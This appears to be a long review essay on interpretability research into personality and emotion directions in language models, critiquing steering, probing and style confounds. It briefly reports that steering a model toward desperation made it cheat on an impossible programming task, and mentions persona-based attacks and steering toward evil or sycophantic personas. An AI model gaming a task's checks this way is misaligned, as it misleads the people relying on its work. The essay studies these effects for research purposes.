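Most experiments on personality directions steer the model instead of reading from it. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. Courtis and Hu found the features that differed most between text high and low in a trait, then strengthened some and weakened others while the model wrote journal entries.

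Their prompts included style instructions as well as personality traits. The example for high extraversion specifies "a lively and sociable tone", and the one for low extraversion specifies a "calm and concise manner".

Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and human judges saw a steered text next to an unsteered one and chose which showed more of the trait. A result counted as correct only if the judges picked the steered text more than 80% of the time, and unclear cases went into a middle category, so a score of 50% here doesn't mean the judges were guessing.

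| Trait | Correct, language models | Correct, humans |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Courtis and Hu suggest that openness was hard to detect because language models already sound curious and creative by default, which leaves little to add. Alternatively, they suggest, openness may have subtler linguistic signs.

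The high figure for conscientiousness may be partly due to topic. The judges' description of conscientiousness included "work-related experiences", and in one steered entry the writer is "staring at these spreadsheets". An entry about work would meet that criterion even if its writer were lazy. Topic is a different confound from style, but it also lets the judge give the right answer without any evidence of the disposition.

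Courtis and Hu met a version of this problem in their other measure, which compared the embedding of each steered text, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning, with the embeddings of sample texts high in the trait. For openness, the result was reversed, with steering away from the trait making the text more similar to the samples than steering toward it. They warn that embeddings may not distinguish discussing a trait from showing it. An essay praising curiosity might be close to the samples even if its author never tries anything new. The warning applies equally to probes, since activations also encode what a text is about. Courtis and Hu also concede that their method may only shift behaviors and linguistic patterns associated with a trait, without giving the model more of the trait in the psychological sense.

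In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) asked where in the model a persona arises. They studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The six personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless), none of which is a Big Five trait. For each persona, they computed a mean-difference vector at every head and measured how much that head contributed to the whole layer's vector.

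In each model, the same three heads ranked highest for all six personas. They were in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and the researchers named them "style modulation heads". Steering only these heads also disturbed the text less than adding the vector to the full activation after the layer, as most studies do. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the average trait score attainable with coherent text was 60.7 when steering only the heads and 17.8 when steering the full activation. GPT-4.1-mini scored both the trait and the coherence.

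They then gave Qwen a persona prompt and zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads, beginning with layer 20. The trait scores dropped sharply, which did not happen when they zeroed random heads. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable.

This is good evidence that a few heads carry much of what makes a persona visible in these two models, though in two larger models such heads were spread over several layers. The claim that these heads carry style is less well supported. It rests mainly on the finding that the heads matter little for factual knowledge and for following instructions. But the results would look much the same if the heads carried character, since a disposition such as extraversion needn't affect factual knowledge either.

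Izawa and colleagues themselves conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". In Llama, steering the three heads was the best method for nine of twelve tasks, but not for amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Steering models toward these harmful personas at the heads also sometimes reduced knowledge and instruction-following more than steering them elsewhere did.

A change in style is easiest to see in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the answers. The Assistant Axis is the average activations for the model's default assistant character minus the average for the roles it fully played.

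Steering the models slightly away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt another identity. When asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally named its developer, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. With much stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen more often kept to an invented human identity.

The theatrical prose may have come from the choice of roles. Bards, prophets and ghosts are far from the assistant, and in fiction they all speak in an elevated style. If this explanation is right, the vector contains that style as well as distance from the assistant, like the mixed direction in the earlier arithmetic. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

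The axis also affects what the models will do, so it probably carries more than diction. Llama recommended vandalism when prompted to be an eco-extremist, but recommended boycotts when it was also steered toward the assistant end. In Qwen and Llama, preventing activations from moving too far from that end cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

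### Why successful steering cannot settle the matter

We would expect steering to raise a trait score whether the direction carries the trait, the style or both. If a direction carries only an effusive style, adding it makes the model gush, and a judge that associates gushing with extraversion raises the extraversion score. Nagao and colleagues got effects of this kind with a single sentence about tone.

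A judge who ignored tone completely would make steering tests more reliable, but would not show whether a direction works as a probe. Adding the mixed direction from the earlier arithmetic, v = a + 0.9b, to an activation adds all of the trait part, a, with the unwanted part, 0.9b, as a side effect. The model may then really behave in a more outgoing way, and the judge would confirm it. But v still misclassifies the organizer and the recluse when used as a probe, because the unwanted part can outweigh the trait part in the probe's score.

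Steering seems to change more than tone. Frising and Balcells used it to change which self-descriptions a model picked from a fixed list, where tone can't show, and in the boycott example from Llama, the advice changed. Both results suggest that these directions contain some content, but they don't show how much of a probe's score on ordinary text comes from that content, so style may still confound the probe.

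Failure to steer is no better as a test, because a probe can easily read a property along a direction that has little effect on what the model writes. *The Steerable Self* compares ways of changing Big Five traits in small Llama models. Adding mean-difference vectors raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer, but steering with directions taken from probes did not reliably change behavior.

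### A stable score

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) propose Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), a four-step measure that uses activations to score the model's own personality, with no character in the prompt.

1. The model answers questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it, and a neutral one.
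2. GPT-4.1-mini scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The averages are called high and low here.
3. The activations are averaged over each set of answers. Subtracting the suppressed average from the promoted one gives the vector p, and subtracting it from the neutral one gives n.
4. The score depends on how far along p the neutral answers lie:

share = (n · p) / (p · p)

score = low + share × (high − low)

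If the neutral answers lie halfway between the two extremes, the share is 0.5 and the score is midway between low and high. The share is kept between 0 and 1.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with ten sets of prompts for each type of variation. PVNI varied least for every trait and model. When the questions changed, Qwen's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.5 with PVNI, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored open-ended answers directly and 10.5 on a 50-item questionnaire. This stability is an advantage because a measure that changes widely when questions are rephrased is of little use for comparing models.

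A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the trait and style directions are the same as before, at right angles with lengths 1 and 3, and that the promoting prompt produces both while the suppressing prompt produces neither. Let high be 90 and low be 10. A model that is outgoing but plain-spoken by default then gets a share of 1/10 and a score of 18, while one that gushes but has no outgoing disposition gets a share of 9/10 and a score of 82. Rewording the questions would hardly change either score if each model kept its usual manner of speaking.

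The published scores also show that stable methods can disagree. Llama's neuroticism score was 32.1 with PVNI (standard deviation 1.1) and 12.1 with the judge's direct scoring (standard deviation 3.1), both on the judge's 100-point scale. The 20-point gap is far larger than either method's variation, so at least one method is inaccurate, and we can't tell which from their consistency.

Ma and colleagues claim that their estimates vary less across prompts, not that the absolute levels are correct, and they note that a stable estimate may be an incomplete stand-in for the trait. The same caution applies to Frising and Balcells, who got the same directions across different prompts, because a style that accompanies the trait under every prompt would be just as stable.

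### Style as part of the trait

All of this treats style as contamination, but one could reasonably object that traits include ways of acting, and talking is one of them. Chatting eagerly to strangers is part of what we mean by extraversion, as well as a sign of it. The objection is stronger for a language model in conversation, because producing text is all it does. Nagao and colleagues lean this way when they argue that expressive style shapes perceived personality "rather than merely changing the surface form of responses".

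If they are right, removing style from a direction also removes some of the trait. The amount depends on the angle θ between the trait and style directions, because deleting the style component leaves the trait direction with sin θ of its length. The trait direction keeps its full length at 90 degrees, 87% at 60 degrees, and half at 30 degrees. A researcher who removes everything that looks like style could end up with a weak probe and wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of the trait.

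The objection's strength depends on the trait. It is entirely right about formality. It is plausible for agreeableness, since putting bad news gently is itself kind. It is much weaker for conscientiousness, which mostly means keeping promises and finishing work. Yet in the dialogues of Nagao and colleagues, style affected conscientiousness scores more than those of any other trait. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because a speaker told to be rational may also plan more carefully. But a sober tone doesn't make a speaker reliable, so a judge or probe that scores it as reliability is wrong.

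The objection also concerns what people with a trait typically do, whereas a probe has to classify individuals. Eager talk can be part of extraversion in general even if some extraverts don't talk that way. The union organizer's clipped sentences are relevant to how she comes across, but her evenings in company are a better guide to whether she'll accept an invitation.

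## Probing for emotions that are hidden or never expressed

To test whether a probe detects more than style, researchers need text in which a character has some property but doesn't show it. The most detailed published experiment with such text, run by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5, concerns emotions rather than traits. Their main emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, so they can't track the anger of a character who is furious and then spends a page discussing train times. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that detects a speaker's emotion at every token the speaker utters, whether or not the emotion is relevant to the words.

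Their final probe picked the right emotion out of 15 about three times in four, even when the speaker was concealing it. They still doubted that the probe had detected a lasting emotional state, with good reason, given how they built the data.

### Five kinds of scene

Sofroniew and colleagues used a language model to generate short scenes in five conditions. Every scene opens with a preamble that names a character's real emotion, and then the character speaks. The conditions differ in how the speech relates to the emotion.

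A useful comparison for the probe is a hypothetical classifier that is given only the character's own lines, not the preamble, and predicts the emotion they convey. With 15 equally common emotions, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

In the *naturally expressed* condition, the preamble names the emotion and explains why the character feels it, and the dialogue reflects it. For example, a man who is angry about his neighbor's fence sounds angry when he talks about it. The wording reader should do very well here because the emotion shows in the text.

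In the *hidden* condition, the preamble also gives a reason for concealment. The prompt requires the character's words to "fully reflect" a different emotion, with no hints of the real one. In the published example, Cameron has just lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate because his medical bills are mounting. He stays calm in front of his coworker Bob to avoid seeming bitter. A probe that reads only wording would mislabel this scene as "calm", and it would mislabel every other scene in this condition too.

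For the *neutral topic* condition, the researchers instead started from existing, emotionless dialogues about everyday matters, and the model wrote only a preamble of two to four sentences. In the preamble, something gives the character the target emotion, and then a friend asks about something else. For example, a woman's dog has died, and her friend asks which bus goes to the airport. Her lines show no sign of grief, so the wording reader can do no better than chance.

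In the *story writing* condition, the character tells a story in which other people clearly show a different emotion. A grieving man might write about children who find a kitten. The wording reader would detect the children's delight.

In the *discussing others* condition, the character talks about someone else's emotion and stays neutral about their own. A frightened nurse might describe how proud her brother is of his new shop, and the wording reader would predict "proud". The prompt doesn't require the two emotions to differ, so the wording reader might occasionally be correct by chance.

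These last two conditions are hard because the text is full of emotion that belongs to someone other than the person the probe is meant to read. A probe that responds to emotional language in general will give wrong answers with high confidence.

### How the probe scored

The researchers pooled the scenes from all five conditions, took activations at the character's turns, and fitted a logistic regression to identify the target emotion. They held out 10% of the data for testing. In the table, the probe's scores are measured, but the wording reader's scores are inferred from the prompts.

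| Condition | Emotion the wording reader names | Wording reader's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | The target | High | 71.3% |
| Hidden | The displayed emotion | 0% | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | None, so it guesses | 6.7% | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, story writing | The story characters' | 0% | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | The other person's | 0 to 7% | 82.6% |

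The caption to the published results draws the natural conclusion, that the probe "tracks internal emotional state well above chance" even when the character never expresses the emotion. The scores certainly don't look like those of a wording reader, which would be best in the first row and useless in the second and fourth. The probe did slightly worse on open emotions than on hidden ones. (That gap may be chance. Sofroniew and colleagues don't report how many scenes they tested in each condition. With 300 in each, a difference of this size could easily arise by luck, but with 2,000 it would be very unlikely.)

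The mixture of conditions explains why the probe doesn't behave as if it only reads the wording. Four of the five conditions contain text that conveys an emotion, but only one of those four conveys the target emotion. If the four were equally common and the nurse's emotion always differed from her brother's, the conveyed emotion would be the right answer 25% of the time, and each of the other 14 emotions would be right about 5% of the time. The conveyed emotion would then be some help, but much less than whatever allowed the probe to reach 76%. Like balancing style across the two groups in the earlier arithmetic, mixing the conditions makes the misleading cue a poor basis for the answer.

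The mixed probe's 76% on hidden emotions doesn't show that a probe trained on expressive text would find an emotion that a character conceals, because the mixed probe saw labeled examples of concealment during training and had thousands of entries per activation to use. Testing this would require a probe trained only on the naturally expressed scenes and evaluated on the hidden ones. Sofroniew and colleagues report no such test of this probe. It is the test that matters most for personality probes, since most of them learn from expressive text.

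### What the displayed emotion gives away

The probe could predict the hidden emotion from the displayed one if the scheme paired certain emotions too often. For example, if half of all the calm speakers were hiding desperation, a classifier could label every calm speaker "desperate" and be right half the time.

The researchers avoided this in a closely related set of dialogues, which they used to study how speakers deflect emotions. They paired each of the 15 target emotions with each of the 14 others as the display. That makes 210 pairs, and they generated 100 dialogues for each, or 21,000 in all. The paper doesn't explicitly describe the same crossing for the mixed probe's hidden scenes, but suppose it applied there too. A speaker who displays calm is then equally likely to be hiding any of the other 14 emotions, so the best possible guess is right

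1/14 = 7.1%

of the time. This is a little better than 6.7%, because the display rules out one answer. It is nowhere near 76%, so the displayed emotion can't be the probe's main source.

But the 7.1% limit applies only to the displayed emotion, and the conversation contains other clues. Bob tells him, "I thought for sure it would be you this time," and then asks whether Cameron is upset. A reader who never saw the preamble could rule out joy and pride at once. If seven of the 15 emotions would make sense for someone who has just lost a promotion, a guess among those seven would be right 14% of the time, twice the limit, even without considering anything Cameron says. The researchers took activations at the speaker's own turns, but those activations also depend on Bob's lines.

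Inferring desperation from a lost promotion relies on content rather than style, and a good human listener does the same. But it would explain some of the accuracy without any lasting representation of Cameron's emotion, because the model could work out again at each turn how people in his position usually feel.

A text's topic can also reveal the emotion. Keeman guarded against this in his own emotion study by using three kinds of situation for each emotion. Grief, for instance, came from bereavement, a ruined career or a breakup. A model that encoded only topics would group grief over a death with other emotions about death rather than with grief over a career. Sofroniew and colleagues entered topic and emotion separately into their prompts, which makes a similar balance possible. But the writing model still had to invent circumstances to fit the emotion. For a desperate man without a promotion,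 it invented medical bills and a doubting spouse, and it would surely have invented something else for a relieved one.

### The word in the preamble

The researchers hoped to find that the model carries Cameron's desperation forward, so that some signal of it is present at every word he speaks. More simply, the model's attention heads could retrieve the word "desperate" from the preamble's sentence "Privately, Cameron is desperate" whenever he speaks.

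Sofroniew and colleagues found something very similar with their main emotion vectors. They wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both people. When a later word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the vector for calm was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently linked each emotion to the person who had it and retrieved it when that person came up again. In the five-condition scenes, every turn begins with the speaker's name, so the model has a cue to retrieve the emotion each time.

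All five preamble prompts require the real emotion to be named, so the experiment can't distinguish a probe for Cameron's state from a probe for the emotion word last used about him. Keeman's objection to emotion keywords applies here too. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) addresses this problem with 192 short narratives that evoke an emotion through the situation alone.

A probe that detects an emotion only after the narrator has named it gives its user no new information. Anyone who wants to detect a concealed emotion is presumably working with text that never names it. If the model retrieves "desperate" every time Cameron speaks, it does in some sense track his desperation, but that doesn't make the probe useful for finding concealed emotions.

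### Traces left by the writer

In four of the five conditions, the model wrote the preamble and the speech together, with the target emotion in its instructions. For the hidden scenes, the instructions also ruled out hints, but the model can only leave out hints it recognizes, and many are subtle. Cameron, for example, ends with "There's always another chance," which would be strange if he hadn't just missed one. The model would probably have written a different line if he had been hiding delight behind the same calm. None of his lines sounds desperate, but calm speech that hides desperation may still read differently from calm speech that hides delight, and logistic regression can learn such differences from enough examples.

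Sofroniew and colleagues raise a related worry about another of their datasets, in which they randomly assigned emotions to a human and an AI speaker. They suggest that the writing model may have followed the instructions slightly better when the two emotions made a natural pair. The same could be true of a real emotion and a displayed one. Fiction often shows characters hiding fear behind cheerfulness but rarely pride behind fear, and text written for an unusual pair might be recognizably stilted.

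There is some independent evidence that the writer of a dataset affects what researchers extract from it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports emotion vectors for two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, built from two sets of stories, one written by each model. The second main direction among the vectors matched human ratings of arousal (how excited or quiet an emotion is) better with the Gemma stories (a correlation of up to 0.45) than with the Apertus stories (below 0.21). This held in both models, so the difference came from the stories and not from the model that processed them. Because the result concerns openly expressed emotion, it shows only that writers differ in the cues they supply, not that they leave traces of an emotion they are told to hide.

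As with the extraverts' speeches, testing on held-out scenes from the same source can't expose this problem.

### Dialogues written before the emotion was chosen

The neutral-topic condition is the most informative of the five because its dialogues were written before anyone chose an emotion for the speaker, so the speaker's lines can't contain traces of it. The probe scored 38.6% in this condition, by far its worst result.

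Sofroniew and colleagues don't discuss this connection, but it suggests that the writer's traces account for a good part of the probe's success elsewhere. If the preamble helped equally in every condition, it would contribute 38.6% on its own, and the generated speech would add another 37 percentage points in the hidden and story scenes and 44 in the scenes about other people. These numbers are rough, since the contributions of two sources of information rarely just add together.

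The same result is also the experiment's best evidence that an unexpressed emotion affects later activations. An accuracy of 38.6% is almost six times chance. The dialogue can't have supplied the information about the emotion, so it must come from the preamble, either because the model carried the emotion forward or because it retrieved the word.

But the conditions also differ in other ways, one of which could explain the low score without appealing to traces. A language model processes text to predict what comes next. Cameron is talking about the event that made him desperate, so his desperation is relevant to almost everything he might say. Knowing that a woman is grieving for her dog helps little in predicting what she'll say about the airport bus, so the model may use the preamble less in her case, no matter who wrote the dialogue.

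The story and discussing-others conditions count somewhat against this explanation. The speaker's own emotion is supposed to be irrelevant there too, but the probe was right about twice as often as on neutral topics. However, those scenes are about emotions, which may prompt the model to look up the speaker's. Their preambles may also be simpler. The discussing-others prompt requires little more than a sentence saying that the character feels a certain emotion about a topic, so the emotion word may appear close to the speech, with little other text to distract from it. The writer's traces still seem the more likely explanation for most of the gap, but confirming this would require swapping the preambles of finished dialogues or giving a classifier the dialogues alone.

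### The probe on ordinary documents

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the mixed probe over a large collection of natural documents and examined the highest-scoring passages for each emotion. In a similar check, the top passages for their main emotion vectors had clearly illustrated the right emotion. The mixed probe's top passages contained little discernible emotional content, and its activations were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the probe may have "overfit to idiosyncratic patterns in the training data".

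The probe's top passages had nothing to do with emotion, which counts against two explanations of what it learned. If it had learned to detect a speaker's lasting emotion, it should have responded to text like an enraged letter to a newspaper, because people who show anger usually feel it and the probe's training included openly angry speakers. If it had learned to retrieve a named emotion, it should have responded to text like a novel in which the narrator mentions that Anna is furious and Anna then speaks without showing it. The result suggests that the probe relied heavily on peculiarities of the generated scenes. This is an inference from the paper's results, since the paper doesn't separate the explanations this way.

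Top-scoring passages are an imperfect test because they show only the extreme end of what a direction responds to. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 main emotion vectors in Google's Gemma-2-27B, using 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least 52% of the vectors reached their highest value on a token that can't express a concept. Even in documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors as a group still carried meaning, since their main axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, not far below the 0.81 for Claude.

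So an odd-looking peak doesn't prove that a probe has learned nothing. But Hollowell looked at single tokens, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found whole passages without emotional content, as well as weak activations throughout. Hollowell's finding may be weaker evidence against a direction than either of the other two.

### Emotions that appear only where they matter

If the mixed probe didn't find a lasting emotional state, there may have been none, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read at every token. Sofroniew and colleagues ran several experiments with their main emotion vectors to see how long an emotion stays active. They describe the vectors as local, meaning that they track the current phrase or the next one.

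In one experiment, a user tells the assistant that his ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message, which describes a big anniversary party, is the same in both versions. In the early layers, the vector for happiness differed mainly at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all during the description of the party. In the late layers, some of the difference continued into the identical text. There it was largest at the word "throwing", early in the sentence about the party, and then persisted at a low level until it became pronounced again at the colon after "Assistant", where the model was about to reply with either congratulations or concern.

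The state of the marriage affected the model's activations throughout the message, so a "local" vector can still reflect information from outside the current phrase. But the effect was strongest where that information was useful for the model's task. A probe applied to the words "live music" would have found a much weaker effect than one applied to the colon.

The vectors also didn't always match anyone's feelings. In a variant of the Tylenol test, the user feels great and asks for help getting more. When the message gave the dose as a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the vector for terror rose on the user's own words. The user shows no terror and, judging by the message, feels none, so the vector seems to reflect how alarming the situation is. This makes it harder to use such a vector to detect a speaker's hidden emotion, because it could score high when a calm speaker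 is in frightening circumstances.

The same holds when the model writes fiction. In their summary for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues explain that the vectors follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story about her, and may return to Claude's own once the story ends. The story-writing condition instead requires a signal of the author's grief that persists while the author writes about the children playing with the kitten.

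An emotion representation can still influence what a model does without showing in its words. When the researchers steered the model toward desperation during a programming task with an impossible speed requirement, it cheated in every run, compared with 30% of runs without steering. In the example they published, its reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Because the researchers induced the desperation, we can't infer from this experiment how often this happens without steering.

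### Information that stays where it was

A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, because the brain's activity and chemistry maintain the mood. A language model doesn't need to maintain an emotion this way, because it can retrieve information from earlier tokens. For every token, its attention mechanism stores a key, which determines when later tokens retrieve information from it, and a value, which is the information they retrieve. Cameron's desperation could stay in the keys and values of the preamble and be retrieved only when something he is about to say depends on it. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this one of two likely explanations for their negative result. The other is that the activations encode the emotion at every token, but in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect.

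Research on a much simpler kind of memory makes the first explanation more credible. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models follow the contents of boxes. Each text describes what is in each box, then describes operations that change the contents, and ends with a question about one box. Probes could recover that box's contents at the end of the text, but they couldn't recover the updated contents from the phrases that described the operations. The model evidently worked out the answer only after the question identified the box, rather than updating the contents of each box as it read.

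Similarly, a model might be able to identify Cameron as desperate, yet its activations might show no trace of this while he talks about next quarter's projects. But a speaker's mood affects word choice in a way that the contents of a box do not, so keeping a mood active is more useful to a model than keeping track of a box that nobody has asked about.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, report longer-lasting signals. They trained probes on about 400,000 Reddit utterances balanced across seven basic emotions, and found that the initial emotional tone remained detectable for hundreds of tokens in Qwen3 and Llama models. This may still be consistent with the idea that emotion representations are local. A reply to a frightened person usually keeps addressing their fear, with reassurance and then advice, so the emotion stays relevant and the words of the reply also reveal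 it. The neutral-topic scenes come closer to testing persistence because the conversation moves on to something else.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

When a probe trained on expressive text fails to find a hidden emotion, its score alone doesn't show why. The probe may have learned style instead of emotion, or the model may not be representing the emotion at the tested tokens, in which case even a perfect probe would fail.

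Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose Cameron speaks 40 tokens, and his desperation is at full strength, 1, in the four just after Bob asks whether he's upset and 0 in the rest. The average over his speech is 4/40 = 0.1, so a probe that uses this average with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the desperation. A probe applied only to those four tokens would detect it.

The researchers' results depended on which token they probed. They gave the model eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one the researchers expected in the reply, and compared emotion scores at two points with the average over the reply. Scores at the colon after "Assistant" correlated with those of the reply at 0.87, while scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.59. The model prepares its reply at the colon, so that is a natural place to look for an emotion that is about to affect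 behavior. It is less suitable for detecting what the speaker feels but won't show, because the model may already be preparing the emotion the speaker will display.

A low score is harder to learn from than a high one, although a high one is easier to overinterpret, as the 76% shows. When the emotion is hidden, researchers can at least stop the dialogue and ask the model how Cameron feels. A correct answer would prove that the information was available in the context, but not that it was active while he spoke.

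The experiments described here don't establish whether traits behave like emotions in this respect. A trait lasts longer than an emotion, so it might be more useful for a model to keep it active throughout a character's speech, but a trait often matters less to any particular sentence. If Cameron were also unusually punctual, this would help the model predict his answer when Bob proposes lunch at noon, but it would be of almost no use while they discuss who got the promotion. If a probe found no punctuality in the discussion of the promotion, the probe might be bad, or it might work but have been applied to tokens where the model wasn't representing the trait.

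## What a probe learns from examples of concealment

Training a probe on characters who hide their feelings is meant to keep it from relying on expressive style, but it may learn their manner of hiding instead. For example, the preamble may describe a man as furious while his words are calm. The probe can't use angry wording to detect his fury, but he may change the subject, insist that everything is fine, or be a little too polite. If the probe learns these signs from many such scenes, it will give a high score to people who brush off questions and a low one to people who are furious and say so.

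Sofroniew and colleagues seem to have built such a probe unintentionally. In an appendix to their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for vectors that represent a speaker's inner emotion even when the speaker doesn't show it. They concluded that they had instead found vectors for "emotion deflection", meaning an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. The experiment covers only emotions. Its conclusion is probably right, though some of the arguments for it are weak.

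### Building vectors from hidden emotions

The vectors come from the 21,000 dialogues, which pair each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion. Each emotion is therefore hidden in 1,400 dialogues.

Cameron, for example, hides his desperation over the lost promotion. When Bob brings up the promotion, Cameron praises the man who got it, and when Bob asks whether he is upset, he says that these things work out how they're supposed to.

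The researchers computed the desperation vector by averaging the activations over everything Cameron and the other secretly desperate speakers said. They then subtracted the average across all 15 hidden emotions and, as with the story-based vectors, removed the main directions of neutral text.

The subtraction removes most of Cameron's calm, because the 1,400 desperate speakers display 14 different emotions in equal numbers. It also removes any general signs of concealment, since every speaker in the dataset is hiding something. But it can't remove signs specific to hiding desperation. The prompt called for a reason to conceal the emotion, and people probably hide desperation for different reasons than they hide pride, and in different words. The resulting vector could represent desperation, the word "desperate" in the preamble, or the usual way of hiding desperation, because the three always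 occur together in these dialogues.

### Denials in ordinary documents

The researchers ran the vectors over the same natural documents they had used to test the mixed probe, whose top passages had little to do with emotion. The deflection vectors for negative emotions did much better. The anger vector responded to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they might well have been angry. The desperation vector responded to "No no no, it's just family stuff," a character's reply when asked if something was wrong. Ordinary documents have no preamble naming the hidden emotion, so the vectors can't depend entirely on retrieving a word from one.

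The deflection vectors also carry information about which emotion is being deflected. Each negative deflection vector makes words for its own emotion more likely as the next token, so the anger vector is more than a general detector of evasiveness.

Some of these matches may simply reflect grammar. "I am not angry" contains both an emotion word and a negation. When Hollowell rebuilt the story-based vectors in Gemma, negated contractions were among the irrelevant tokens that activated them, for instance in the passages for desperation and surprise. If Claude's deflection vectors also respond to negation, some denials may rank high merely because they contain "not" or "don't". Negation can't explain every match, since "it's okay" contains none.

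The vectors for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that people seldom conceal positive emotions, and that what they show instead varies more. If so, this supports the idea that the vectors capture a way of hiding emotion. The preambles named hidden happiness as plainly as hidden anger, so a vector that only recorded the named emotion should have worked equally well for both.

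### Overlap with the story-based vectors

The deflection vectors had very low cosine similarity to their story-based counterparts, which suggests that the anger deflection vector and the story-based anger vector represent different things. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The anger deflection vector was closer to the story-based vectors for "docile" and "hurt", which people tend to show when they are not showing anger.

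So deflection vectors might just be mixtures of displayed emotions. To check, the researchers took the main directions that account for 99% of the variation among the story-based vectors and removed them from each deflection vector. About 80% of each vector's length remained.

The 80% is easy to misread, because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem instead of adding up. Squared lengths do add up:

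0.8² = 0.64 remains, so 0.36 was removed

The removed part, which is the overlap with the story emotions, therefore had 60% of the original length, or 36% of the squared length. The 171 story-based vectors can span at most 170 independent directions, because subtracting their average uses one up. Anthropic hasn't published how many numbers each of Claude's activations contains, but in a model with 4,096, such as Llama-2-7B, a random vector would have on average at most 170/4,096, or about 4%, of its squared length in those directions. So the deflection vectors overlap with the story emotions much more than a random direction would, but most of each vector lies outside them.

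The remainder still promoted words for the hidden emotion and responded to people who weren't expressing it, so displayed emotions can't fully explain the vectors. But the remainder could contain anything that regularly accompanies a particular hidden emotion in the dialogues, including a way of hiding it. Its size therefore doesn't show that it represents a feeling.

The low similarity doesn't rule out a feeling either. In other dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for the present speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's. A model can evidently use quite different directions for the same emotion depending on which speaker has it, so a concealed emotion might have its own direction too.

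### Steering toward denial

The researchers next steered the model with these vectors as it wrote replies for a character called David. In each prompt, David has a strong negative emotion, and his friend Alice tells him she knows about it and offers to help. Without steering, David admits the emotion. The table summarizes the published replies with steering.

| David's emotion | Steering toward the deflection vector | Steering against the story-based vector |
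|---|---|---|
| Sadness | He says he is fine and needs to be alone | He says he is glad and really excited |
| Desperation | He denies it twice and says he is a little down | He says he feels a bit overwhelmed |
| Anger | He says he is "just so hurt" | He says he is very happy |
| Fear | He says he is a man and fears nothing | He says he is in a bit of a bind |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the contrast as evasive denial in the middle column and a more genuinely positive tone in the last. Their examples only partly fit this description. David denies his sadness, desperation and fear, but he replaces his anger with hurt, which is at least consistent with the geometry. Steering against the story-based vectors makes him positive about his grandmother's death and his wife's infidelity, but his other two replies are only milder. Four examples are too few to show how often any of this happens.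 It would also help to know whether steering toward calm makes David play down his troubles in the same way.

Adding the deflection vector for sadness makes David say that he is fine, even though the vector promotes words for sadness. This is still evidence that the vector doesn't simply mean "David is sad", because then we would expect more open grief. But David would give the same denial whether the vector meant "David is sad and hiding it" or "David is brushing off a question about sadness". We can't tell from his words which meaning is right, because the two differ only in what he feels.

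### Insults, injustices and compliments

The next test used messages to the assistant itself. Eight prompts described an injustice, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's life savings. Nine attacked the assistant, such as by calling it useless or threatening to have it shut down. The controls were calm and neutral prompts on topics like making soup or the freezing point of water.

When users attacked the assistant, the anger deflection vector was active on the assistant's turn, while the story-based anger vector was not. The assistant typically answers such attacks very calmly. When users reported an injustice, the assistant didn't hold back its negative reaction, and the deflection vector was inactive on both turns. The deflection vector was slightly active on the controls, but this activity disappeared once the researchers removed the story-emotion components, so it probably came from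 the displayed calm.

The appendix's best evidence is the contrast between injustice and insult. Both are reasons for anger, but the assistant stays composed only when users insult it, and the vector tracks that composure.

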